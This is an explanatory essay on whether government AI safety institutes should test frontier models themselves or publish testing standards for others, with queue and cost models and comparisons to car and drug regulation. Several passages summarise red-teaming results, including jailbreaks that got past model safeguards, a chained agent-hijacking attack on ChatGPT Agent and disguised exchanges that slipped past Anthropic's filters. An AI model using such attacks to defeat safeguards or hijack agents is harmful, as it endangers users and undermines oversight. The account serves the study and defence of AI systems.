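# Shared safety standards or testing by one government agency: which keeps up with fast-moving AI?

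## The 2024 proposal to set standards instead of testing every model

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to examine advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Until then, the companies that built the systems had done most of this checking, and nobody outside could verify what they found. A government that wants to check for itself can have its staff test each system, or have them publish a description of the tests for other governments, companies and independent testers to run.

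In February 2024, Marc Warner told The Guardian that the new British institute should write "really brilliant standards" that other governments and companies could use for their own red teaming, in which specialists play the part of a misuser and try to make the system do harm. He called this a "much more scalable, long-term vision". Warner was chief executive of Faculty AI, a London company that was helping the institute with its work. He said the institute had made a "really great start" and doubted that he had ever seen anything in government move so fast. But the technology was moving fast too, and an institute that took on all the vetting could find itself "red teaming everything". A backlog would then build up, he argued, because the staff would not "have the bandwidth to get to all the models fast enough".

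Warner objected to the institute "trying to do everything itself", but he did not ask it to stop testing. That leaves room for an agency that tests a few of the most worrying models and passes the rest to others. The institute was already moving that way, having conceded the week before the article appeared that it could not test all released models. A government spokesperson said that governments had a key role in testing and praised the institute's work, but did not take up the suggestion about standards.

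He also had money at stake. Faculty sold testing services, and its work for the institute included helping to test whether prompts could make a model breach its own safety guidelines. If governments and companies around the world began testing to a British standard, Faculty could expect a good deal of new business because it had worked with the people who wrote it. But Faculty was already earning money from the arrangement he was criticising, and an institute that tested everything would presumably have needed more contractors. His financial interest therefore doesn't clearly favour either approach, and it is not a reason to dismiss his argument.

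### Writing the test, running it, deciding what follows

The question of who should test AI covers three jobs: writing the test, running it, and deciding what follows from the result. A test might check, for example, whether a model gives serious help to a person planning a cyberattack.

The writers choose the tasks. They might build ten practice computer networks with known weaknesses, specify which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and decide how to score a partly successful break-in. This takes security expertise, and perhaps secret knowledge of how real attackers work. Running the test instead takes access to the model, computing power, and staff with the time to set up the networks and record each attempt. If the model breaks into six of the ten, someone must decide whether the company may release it, must strengthen its safeguards first, or may sell it only to vetted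 customers. That decision requires a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, which technical skill cannot settle.

Nothing forces the three jobs into one pair of hands. A national agency could write the cyberattack test, a private laboratory in another country could run it, and a regulator or minister could act on the score. Older industries have divided the work in different ways. For cars, a single American agency does nearly all of it. As the Associated Press described in a report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration run cars with dummies inside into walls, analyse and publish the data, and prescribe national safety standards. Medicines work differently. Regulators set the standard of evidence, companies supply the results of clinical trials, and regulators then have the last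 word on sale, a comparison that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) uses to criticise the British arrangement for AI. (The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research body that studies the effects of AI on society.)

In that British arrangement, the government's institute writes and runs the tests, and the company decides whether to release its system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that set the institute up, says the institute is not responsible for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system "safe". Staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that such testing is close to pointless unless the law lets a public body refuse approval before a product reaches the market.

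Warner's proposal would change only who runs the tests, giving that job to others while the institute continues to write them. In the interview, he left open who should act on the results. A company releasing a model despite a worrying result is therefore not evidence for or against his proposal, because the problem is who decides on release, and it would have happened under either published standards or government testing. A testing backlog is relevant because it is a problem with running the tests.

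### The terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned early evaluations in four areas: help for malicious users, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. The department defined evaluations as systematic assessments and said they were not pass/fail tests.

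Red teaming is one kind of evaluation. The practice comes from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system to find its faults. A red teamer testing whether a chatbot will help with a chemical weapon might pose as a teacher, or split the request into pieces that each look harmless. Other evaluations have no attacker, only a fixed set of questions and a marking key. Warner seems to have used "red teaming" loosely to mean all testing, which obscures a difficulty for his own proposal. Red teaming is harder to standardize than a set of questions, which is easy to write down and hand to a stranger. Good red teamers improvise, so a standard would have to describe something closer to a skill.

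A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the term contested and notes that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model qualifies. An agency that promises to test "frontier models" therefore has some freedom to decide how many models it must test.

Pre-release testing requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, because only the developer has the model before the public can use it. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards body. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers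 frequently give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An outsider who waits for the release usually gets only the version with its safeguards in place.

A shared standard is a published description of how to run, score and report an evaluation, which any competent tester can apply. Through accreditation, an authorised body formally recognises that a particular tester is competent to apply a particular standard.

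Warner meant a standard for a test method, but people also use "standard" for two other things, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the cyberattack example, a test standard would specify the practice networks, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model should get roughly the same figure. A second kind of standard covers a company's internal process, such as who reviews test results before a launch, how staff record incidents and who has the authority to call a halt. A company could follow such a standard fully and still build a dangerous model. The third kind is a threshold, a level that a model must not cross, such as breaking into more than half of the practice networks without human help.

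Standards need thresholds because, without one, nobody has to act on the result of even a well-designed test. They also need an agreed test method, or each company can measure its distance from the threshold in whatever way suits it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee also held that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept. On that view, an expert body can write the test method but should not be left to set the threshold.

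### The two agencies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that the prime minister and technology secretary announced in April 2023. Ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, and made it part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By the time of Warner's interview it had two dozen researchers, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Its founding paper listed three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing safety research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. Setting standards for the world was not among them, although the department saw a role for government in "supporting greater standardisation" of evaluation. In February 2025 the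 government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and moved the focus from matters such as bias towards crime and national security. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* (2025) quotes the fact-checking charity Full Fact calling the change "disappointing". In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide up the parent department's functions, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI's legal position has hardly changed. It is not a regulator and depends on the goodwill of developers, which the House of Commons committee warned in November 2026 does not guarantee access to new models before release.

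The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was meant to contribute to standards from the start. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* reported that its findings would help NIST set standards for security and testing. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep", and she named safety standards among their aims. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But CAISI was still to help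 industry develop voluntary standards. It was also to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". A change in who directs the centre may matter more than the new name. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three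 of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and in November the Associated Press reported that staff were answering informally to a White House office.

Neither agency only tests or only sets standards. A study summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI Safety Institutes* found that the first British, American and Japanese institutes all combined research, standards and cooperation, and that none had regulatory powers.

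### Three positions and the questions between them

Supporters of published standards want a government agency to write the tests and let anyone competent run them. Supporters of central testing want one government agency to run the tests itself. Supporters of supervised private testing want independent testers to run the tests, while a public body sets the rules and checks the testers.

Real proposals often mix shared standards with central testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to have legal powers to inspect models and block their release, a strong form of central testing. Yet its researchers also recommended certification schemes for outside evaluators, as UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports. Outside evaluators are useful because different dangers call for different experts. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic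 policy think tank CEPA, describes two of them. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models could copy themselves and run without human help, and Apollo Research, a London group, looks for deceptive behaviour. An expert interviewed for the same article doubted that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the world. Even people who want private testers may therefore need a public body to write or approve the standards those testers use.

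Five questions divide the three camps, and all of them are at least partly open to evidence.

- How much can one agency test? If AISI and CAISI have kept up with the frontier, the backlog that Warner feared never arrived, and the main reason for handing the work to others is much weaker.
- How quickly does a published test stop being informative? Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, and models may simply improve until nearly all of them score close to full marks. Both problems hurt published standards most, because an agency that runs its own tests can keep the questions secret.
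- How quickly can people write and revise a standard? A committee that takes three years over a method may finish it for models that nobody uses any more.
- Do governments and companies adopt the same standard, and do they get the same results when they apply it? Much of the promised saving comes from testing a model once and having the result count in many places.
- Do testers report truthfully when the company whose model they are testing pays them? Supervised private testing depends on a public body being able to catch the ones who don't, and published standards with no supervisor depend on the testers' honesty alone.

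## The case for published standards that others apply

Writing a good test takes far more work than running it again. For the cyberattack test, security experts spend months building practice networks and attempting the break-ins themselves to see how hard they are. Another laboratory then needs only the files, access to a model and someone competent to follow the instructions. If a government publishes the test, testers in twenty countries can run it at the same time, so the number of results is no longer limited by what the government's own staff can produce.

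Public benchmarks, which are tests published with their questions and scoring rules, give a rough idea of how much more it costs to create a test than to run it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI systems that look things up and write professional reports. Its builders spent about $1,611 on calls to AI models to create the 144 cases. Running a commercial research system on all of them cost between $30 and $307, plus the cost of scoring. The true gap is probably wider, because the $1,611 excludes staff time and the cost of the four-fifths of draft cases that the builders did not use.

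Staff time can easily be the larger expense. METR (2026) measures how long a piece of work an AI agent can complete, and it enlarged its task set for this from 170 tasks to 228. To know how long a task takes, METR has to find a skilled person to do it. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, presumably because each measurement takes at least one professional's working day. An outside tester who uses such a task set benefits from that labour without paying for it. AISI's work already spreads in this way, since *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, uses Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

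Running a copy can be expensive, though. One pass through a common test of programming ability costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the cost in the thousands for some models. The cheapest test in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents on nine benchmarks, averaged $13 a run, but the researchers skipped one pairing of model and test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. A company or a government can pay that, but a small university group often can't, so some competent testers may in practice be excluded.

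Supporters of published standards also want to avoid depending on one office. The American centre, for example, got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, ABC News reported. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outside laboratories with a published method could have kept testing during this time. But if the same office was responsible for revising the method, they would have had to keep using the last version.

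There are good reasons to have a government institute write the standards that others apply. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that these institutes employ technical experts, already work with one another across borders, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together. Few companies could do all this without competitors suspecting them of writing the standards in their own favor.

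### How a backlog builds

Warner's fear of a backlog is easiest to judge with numbers, and the ones here are invented. An agency can complete 4 evaluations a month, and developers at first send it 3 systems a month, which leaves a quarter of its capacity unused. Submissions then grow smoothly, doubling every year, so after t months they arrive at a rate of 3 × 2^(t/12) a month. That rate passes 4 at the end of month 5.

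From then on, the backlog grows each month by the difference between arrivals and completed tests. After one year, developers are sending 6 systems a month and between six and seven are waiting. After two years, they are sending 12 a month and about 62 are waiting. The staff would need more than 15 months to clear that backlog even if nothing else came in. A developer who submitted a model then would probably have replaced it before the result came back.

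Doubling the number of testers would give the agency only one more year before it ran out of capacity. If it had started with twice the staff and could complete 8 evaluations a month, it would have reached its limit in month 17 instead of month 5. Gaining another year would require doubling the staff again.

Waits also lengthen while the agency still has time to spare. Developers don't submit their models at even intervals. Three may arrive in one week and none in the following month, and the staff cannot use the quiet month to test models that nobody has built yet. The busier the agency is, the fewer quiet weeks it has in which to work off a bunch. In the simplest queue model, one team takes systems in order of arrival, the arrivals are random around a steady average, and the length of a test varies randomly too. The average time from submission to result is then

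average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates per month. For an agency that can complete 4 a month, the average time is half a month when 2 systems arrive a month, one month when 3 arrive, two months at 3.5 and five months at 3.8. The test itself takes about a week throughout, and all the rest is waiting. A rise in arrivals of roughly a quarter, from 3 to 3.8, makes the whole process five times as slow.

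The formula holds only if the load stays steady long enough for the queue to settle. In the growing example, arrivals pass 3.8 a month soon after month 4 and keep rising, so the average wait would not have time to reach five months at that point. But waits would get longer well before the agency ran out of capacity. Companies notice such delays early. When the institute was about three months old, big AI firms were pressing the British government to test faster, according to a Financial Times report mentioned in the Guardian article that carried Warner's remarks.

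Dividing the same testers among several laboratories makes delays longer. Suppose the government splits the agency into four separate laboratories, each able to complete one evaluation a month, and sends each a quarter of the original 3 systems a month. The average time to get a result becomes 1 / (1 − 0.75), or four months instead of one. Each test now takes a month because a smaller team runs it, and one laboratory can sit idle while another has a backlog. A published standard shortens delays only by bringing in people who were not testing before.

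Supporters reasonably answer that if developers test their own models to the standard, each new developer brings its own testers, so testing capacity grows with the number of developers. A single agency can't hire fast enough to match that when the number of new developers keeps doubling.

### What the agency saves

A standard has its own costs, so the agency's total effort under each arrangement needs comparing. Let N be the number of systems that need testing in a year, and c the effort of testing one of them, counted in tester-weeks (one tester working for one week). An agency that tests everything itself spends

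N × c

An agency that publishes a standard spends F tester-weeks on each revision and makes r revisions a year. It also retests a share s of the systems, to check that the other testers are doing the job properly. It spends

F × r + s × N × c

The standard saves the agency effort when N, the number of systems a year, is larger than F × r / (c × (1 − s)). Here F is the effort per revision, r is the number of revisions a year, c is the effort per test, and s is the share of systems the agency retests. If a revision takes 100 tester-weeks, a test takes 6, and the agency retests 10% of systems, which are invented but not absurd values, the break-even point is about 37 systems a year with two revisions a year and about 111 with six. The table gives the agency's yearly effort in tester-weeks.

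| Systems a year | Agency tests everything | Standard, 2 revisions a year | Standard, 6 revisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 209 | 609 |
| 40 | 240 | 224 | 624 |
| 95 | 570 | 257 | 657 |
| 150 | 900 | 290 | 690 |

Under published standards, the testing still has to be done. With 95 systems and two revisions a year, the agency's own effort falls from 570 tester-weeks to 257, but companies and private laboratories take on 570 tester-weeks of testing. The total is 827 tester-weeks, 45% more than the agency would have needed alone. In return, the government no longer has to find, hire and pay most of the testers. Total effort falls only where one result replaces several. If three governments would each have tested all 95 systems, they would have needed 1,710 tester-weeks between them, and a single round of testing that all three accept would take much less.

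The comparison is a little unfair to standards because the formula counts all the work of writing tests against them, even though an agency that does all the testing has to write tests too. A published standard takes more work than an in-house test because others must be able to follow it, but some of the 100 tester-weeks would be needed either way. If half were, the break-even point would drop to about 19 systems a year with two revisions and about 56 with six.

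The formula is too favorable to standards that nobody updates, because it measures effort but not whether the test is still any good. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that formal standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. At that rate, r = 0.2 and the break-even point falls to about 4 systems a year, which makes the standard look efficient even if its test is out of date.

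### When the argument fails

The argument so far depends on a large N, but the real number of systems has not been doubling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 119 notable AI models released in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. These figures are not a full count, because they come from a hand-picked list of models that were influential, widely cited or more advanced than the rest, and the compilers keep adding older models as they find them. Even so, they are far from the doubling in the invented queue. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) made 42 of the 95 models released in 2025, so an agency would need good working relations with fairly few developers.

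If only frontier models need testing, the number is smaller still. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will release that used at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run to date. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with no clear upward trend, though the uncertainty range is 6 to 35. At 15 a year, the agency in the table spends 90 tester-weeks if it does everything itself and 209 if it publishes a standard and revises it twice. The hypothetical agency that can complete 4 evaluations a month would also return its results in about 11 days on average. So a government that cares only about the frontier has little reason to prefer standards on grounds of capacity.

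The comparison changes if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability. A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network stays dangerous when a better one comes out, and more developers reach the same level every year. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The yearly increases in Kumar and Manning's median totals imply roughly 32 new models above that threshold in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Under the invented costs, standards revised twice a year would become worthwhile in 2027.

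*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds the same split at a compute threshold ten times higher. Its median projection is about 30 models in total by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but only about 11 a year close to the largest training run. Epoch AI counts a model and the versions developers make by training it further as one entry. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 therefore count once, although some such variants matter in their own right. Kumar and Manning likewise leave out companies that build extra software around someone else's model. An agency that had to look at every variant would face many more than 48 systems a year, and the case for published standards is strongest for that job.

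Frequent rewriting can undo the advantage even when N is large. At six revisions a year, the break-even point is 111 systems, more than the total number of notable models counted for 2025. Some tests need frequent replacement because they become outdated quickly. Within weeks of enlarging its task set, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it.

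The argument also fails where experts are scarce. The formula works only if any laboratory can buy tester-weeks, and for some tests none can. Few people know how attackers get into a power grid, or which laboratory advice would help someone make a pathogen, and some of what they know is secret. If ten laboratories compete for the same specialists, publishing the method adds no testers and each laboratory still has to wait, as in the four-laboratory problem. Writing the standard also takes those specialists away from testing. Publication gets around the shortage only where experts can build their knowledge into the test itself, as with a practice network that scores a break-in automatically. It helps much less with red teaming, which depends on the tester's own skill.

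### The precedent of car safety

American car safety has relied on published standards for almost sixty years. Despite the well-known federal crash tests, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable federal standard, and the law requires them to take "reasonable care" in doing so. The law also requires NHTSA to write the standards in objective terms.

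NHTSA then checks a sample, as it has since 1968. According to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office, staff buy cars from ordinary dealers so that a maker cannot send in a specially prepared one. They pick equipment at random from factories, distribution centres and shops. Independent laboratories under contract run all the compliance tests, following step-by-step procedures that the office writes. When a vehicle appears to fail, engineers investigate, and the maker may have to recall it. Makers who break the rules also face fines of up to $27,168 per violation, according to the handbook.

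NHTSA tests only a small sample. Its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics* lists 118 vehicle tests and 373 equipment tests between April 2024 and March 2025, and the agency ran 117 vehicle tests in 2023. Congress gave its enforcement programmes $15.7 million for 2026, excluding administrative expenses, according to NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, and that money also pays for work on safety defects and odometer fraud. In the formula's terms, the government pays for F and a small s, and the carmakers pay for nearly everything else. The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' lobby, calls this "trust-but verify" and contrasts it with systems in which an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. The council says many makers find the American system stricter, but it has an interest in saying so because that system lets its members certify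 themselves.

NHTSA publishes its test procedures but keeps them separate from its standards, which is worth copying. A procedure may use milder conditions than the standard requires, so the agency warns carmakers that a car that passes the procedure may still violate the standard, and advises them to test more stringently than it does. AI standards bodies could likewise publish a test method and a sample of the tasks, while holding developers to a broader requirement that covers tasks they haven't seen.

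Cars are much easier to test, however. A maker that redesigns a car to do well in a crash test has usually made it safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that trains a model on the test questions may change the score without reducing the danger. A car on a dealer's lot also stays as the factory built it, whereas a company can alter a chatbot overnight. And NHTSA can wait until a car is on sale, because a recall removes most of the danger, but a company that has released a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

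Car standards can also remain useful despite slow rulemaking, because brakes and seat belts change slowly. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). At that pace, an AI standard would describe models that nobody had used for years.

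New designs are a problem even for car safety standards. A notice from NHTSA (2020) covers vehicles too unusual for the agency's own test procedures. Their makers must still certify that they meet the standards, but do not have to design them to fit the test. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a separate voluntary programme to evaluate and oversee self-driving vehicles, according to an article on Mondaq. The car precedent is therefore weakest for the vehicles that most resemble the systems AISI and CAISSI have to test.

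## The case for testing by one government agency

Some tests would be dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs questions about the hardest steps and an answer key that separates useful answers from useless ones, and both would help someone trying to build one. Supporters of central testing therefore want one government agency to run such tests. They add that the agency has no commercial interest in the results, that it can bring scarce experts together, and that it could handle the work because only a few companies build the most dangerous systems.

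### Secret knowledge and secret tests

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published after about a year of testing. To design a useful test, its staff have to trace how a particular ability could lead to harm, which often takes secret information about the people who might attempt it. For example, if most would-be attackers fail at the same step, a model that gets them past it adds far more danger than one that only helps with the other steps. A tester who doesn't know which step it is will misread the score. AISI can ask colleagues who do know, since it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies,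 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Companies seem to agree that they need this knowledge. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes how the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to develop a classifier, a program that picks out suspicious conversations. The government supplied expertise in the subject and Anthropic supplied the engineering. But Anthropic then ran the classifier on its own users' conversations, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the private company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI.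 Apparently, people outside government can run a tool that was designed using secret knowledge. The national-security argument is strongest where the marking key has to stay secret, because then only people with clearance can run the test.

Such a test is also easier to guard in one place. AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members who see only what their work requires. It uses code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release exercise, and regularly stages attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses. It also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, presumably to keep the questions out of training. Twenty laboratories could all adopt these rules, but a leak at any one of them would expose the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar approach in a programme NIST introduced in July 2026,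 which grades models on exclusive data.

Secrecy makes the tests harder to criticise, though, because outside experts cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An agency that keeps every test in one place can also have them all stolen in one break-in.

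### Independence, expertise and workload

A private tester may want future business from the developer, while a government agency does not. AISI's staff list the lack of conflicts of interest among the main benefits of outside testing, including when choosing which risks to test for, since a company might prefer not to look into some. However, they claim this benefit for independent testers in general. The only extra advantage they list for state testers is national security.

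Governments have their own interests in what testing finds. The British department hoped that its institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI, so it had a reason to welcome reassuring results. In the United States, critics of the White House's informal control over CAISSI told ABC News that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the connection could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI has at least been willing to give unwelcome advice. In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Government testers avoid commercial bias, but a change as ordinary as an election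 may be enough to make them politically biased.

The argument about expertise has better evidence. In July 2025 a CAISI team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team first thought the product's defences made both flaws useless to an attacker, but then got past those defences by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) attributes the discovery to the team's mix of conventional security and machine-learning skills. If those specialists had worked in separate laboratories, the security specialists might well have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

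Such people are hard to hire, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite salaries below those in the private sector. Keeping them together also shortens the queue, for the same reason that one large laboratory was faster than four small ones in the invented example.

All this helps only if the agency can get through the work. AISI's staff proposed to ration their effort with three tiers of testing:

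- Light tests run automatically, and the whole process, including checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
- Standard tests add some expert red teaming and a search for new ways to attack the model. They take another one to two weeks, and AISI runs them when the light tests turn up something worrying.
- The deepest tests use full expert red teaming, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model. They take several weeks.

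The workload looks manageable at 15 frontier models a year, roughly the number that Kumar and Manning forecast. If every model gets a two-week light test, eight go on to a two-week standard test, and three of those need six more weeks, the total is 64 weeks of work, which two teams could finish well within a year. But the saving depends on the light tests catching what the deeper ones would have caught. AISI's staff called this an open scientific question and warned that light tests have low accuracy.

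Dangerous systems also don't stay with a few companies for long. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattacks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An agency that tests only the frontier would see a new hacking ability roughly half a year before criminals could download it. That would give hospitals and banks a useful warning, but the agency's tests would not establish whether a particular downloaded model, or a product built on it, is safe.

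### Why the people who write standards need to keep testing

Supporters of central testing also dispute the main idea of Warner's proposal. They think writing standards and running tests depend on each other, so an agency that gave up testing would soon write bad standards.

AISI's staff learned several things early on that they could hardly have learned without testing. They found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. Someone drafting a standard without running tests might have called for testing only one kind and been reassured by a low score. They also found that good testing requires a version of the model without its usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the company's own testers. If a standard did not require this access, outside testers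 would end up measuring how well a model refuses rather than what it can do.

AISI has also learned from working under time pressure. Because a company may be about to launch a model, AISI writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model. Staff also use programs to mark open-ended answers, and calibrate those programs against marks from human experts. A published standard would need rules on this kind of preparation and marking.

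Testing also shows when a standard needs replacing. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network AISI had built for cyberattack tests. An agency that had published the network and then stopped testing would have had to wait to learn this from someone else. OpenAI likewise believes that hands-on work with its systems helps governments write technically sound best practices.

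Testing by a government agency also depends on shared standards. AISI's staff wanted to decide in advance which scores would count as crossing a danger threshold, and they called for a shared standard for those thresholds and for what developers should do when they reach one.

An agency probably needs to do more testing to stay competent when the technology changes quickly. The American car regulator manages with contractors running its compliance tests, but cars change slowly. In the previous section's invented example, the agency retested 10% of systems, which at the frontier would mean one or two models a year. That is probably too few to keep a team in practice. If the agency had to retest half of all systems, publishing a standard with two revisions a year would save effort only above about 67 systems a year, instead of 37. The need to stay in practice is therefore a good reason for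 an agency to keep testing at the frontier, though not to test everything, and it means that standards save less effort than they first appear to.

### What government testers have found

In November 2024 the US institute published its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had become more capable in every area tested, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model break its rules. A month later the institute published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1. According to the dates in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which recounts both evaluations, the o1 report came out 13 days after the model. The institute did the testing before release, but the public could not use the results until afterwards.

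The work became more useful once testers and developers began to work in rounds. From May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to change how it enforced its policies or to further train the programs that watch for misuse. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

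Both governments' testers also examined the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found a range of weaknesses before and after release. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

Most of these details come from the companies whose products had the faults, and they had good reason to choose examples that ended in a fix. NIST confirmed that CAISI had worked with both companies to identify security issues, but NIST and the AI Security Institute (AISI) both referred readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements. Secondhand accounts can also be more favorable than the original. CEPA says AISI found more than a dozen GPT-5 flaws that would have let users develop biological weapons,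 "all of which were fixed before release". OpenAI's own account, which covers ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5, does not go that far. ChatGPT Agent was already on the market when CAISI found two flaws in it, though OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British department's annual report, say AISI's pre-release evaluations found dozens of vulnerabilities in total.

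Government testers clearly find real faults, but it is much less certain that only they could have found them, because they had help that real attackers lack. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A company could give a private tester the same access, though it may be more willing to trust a government with it.

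### Drug approval and its fees

The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines, which makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an obvious model for a strong central agency. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that FDA reviewers evaluate companies' trial data rather than repeat the trials. An AI agency on this pattern would read companies' test reports and run few tests of its own. NIST's work on facial recognition is closer to central testing. Brookings notes that developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST since 2017, and that NIST measures how accurately each one identifies people and ranks the algorithms. This works well partly because a face either matches or doesn't, while few questions about a frontier model are that simple.

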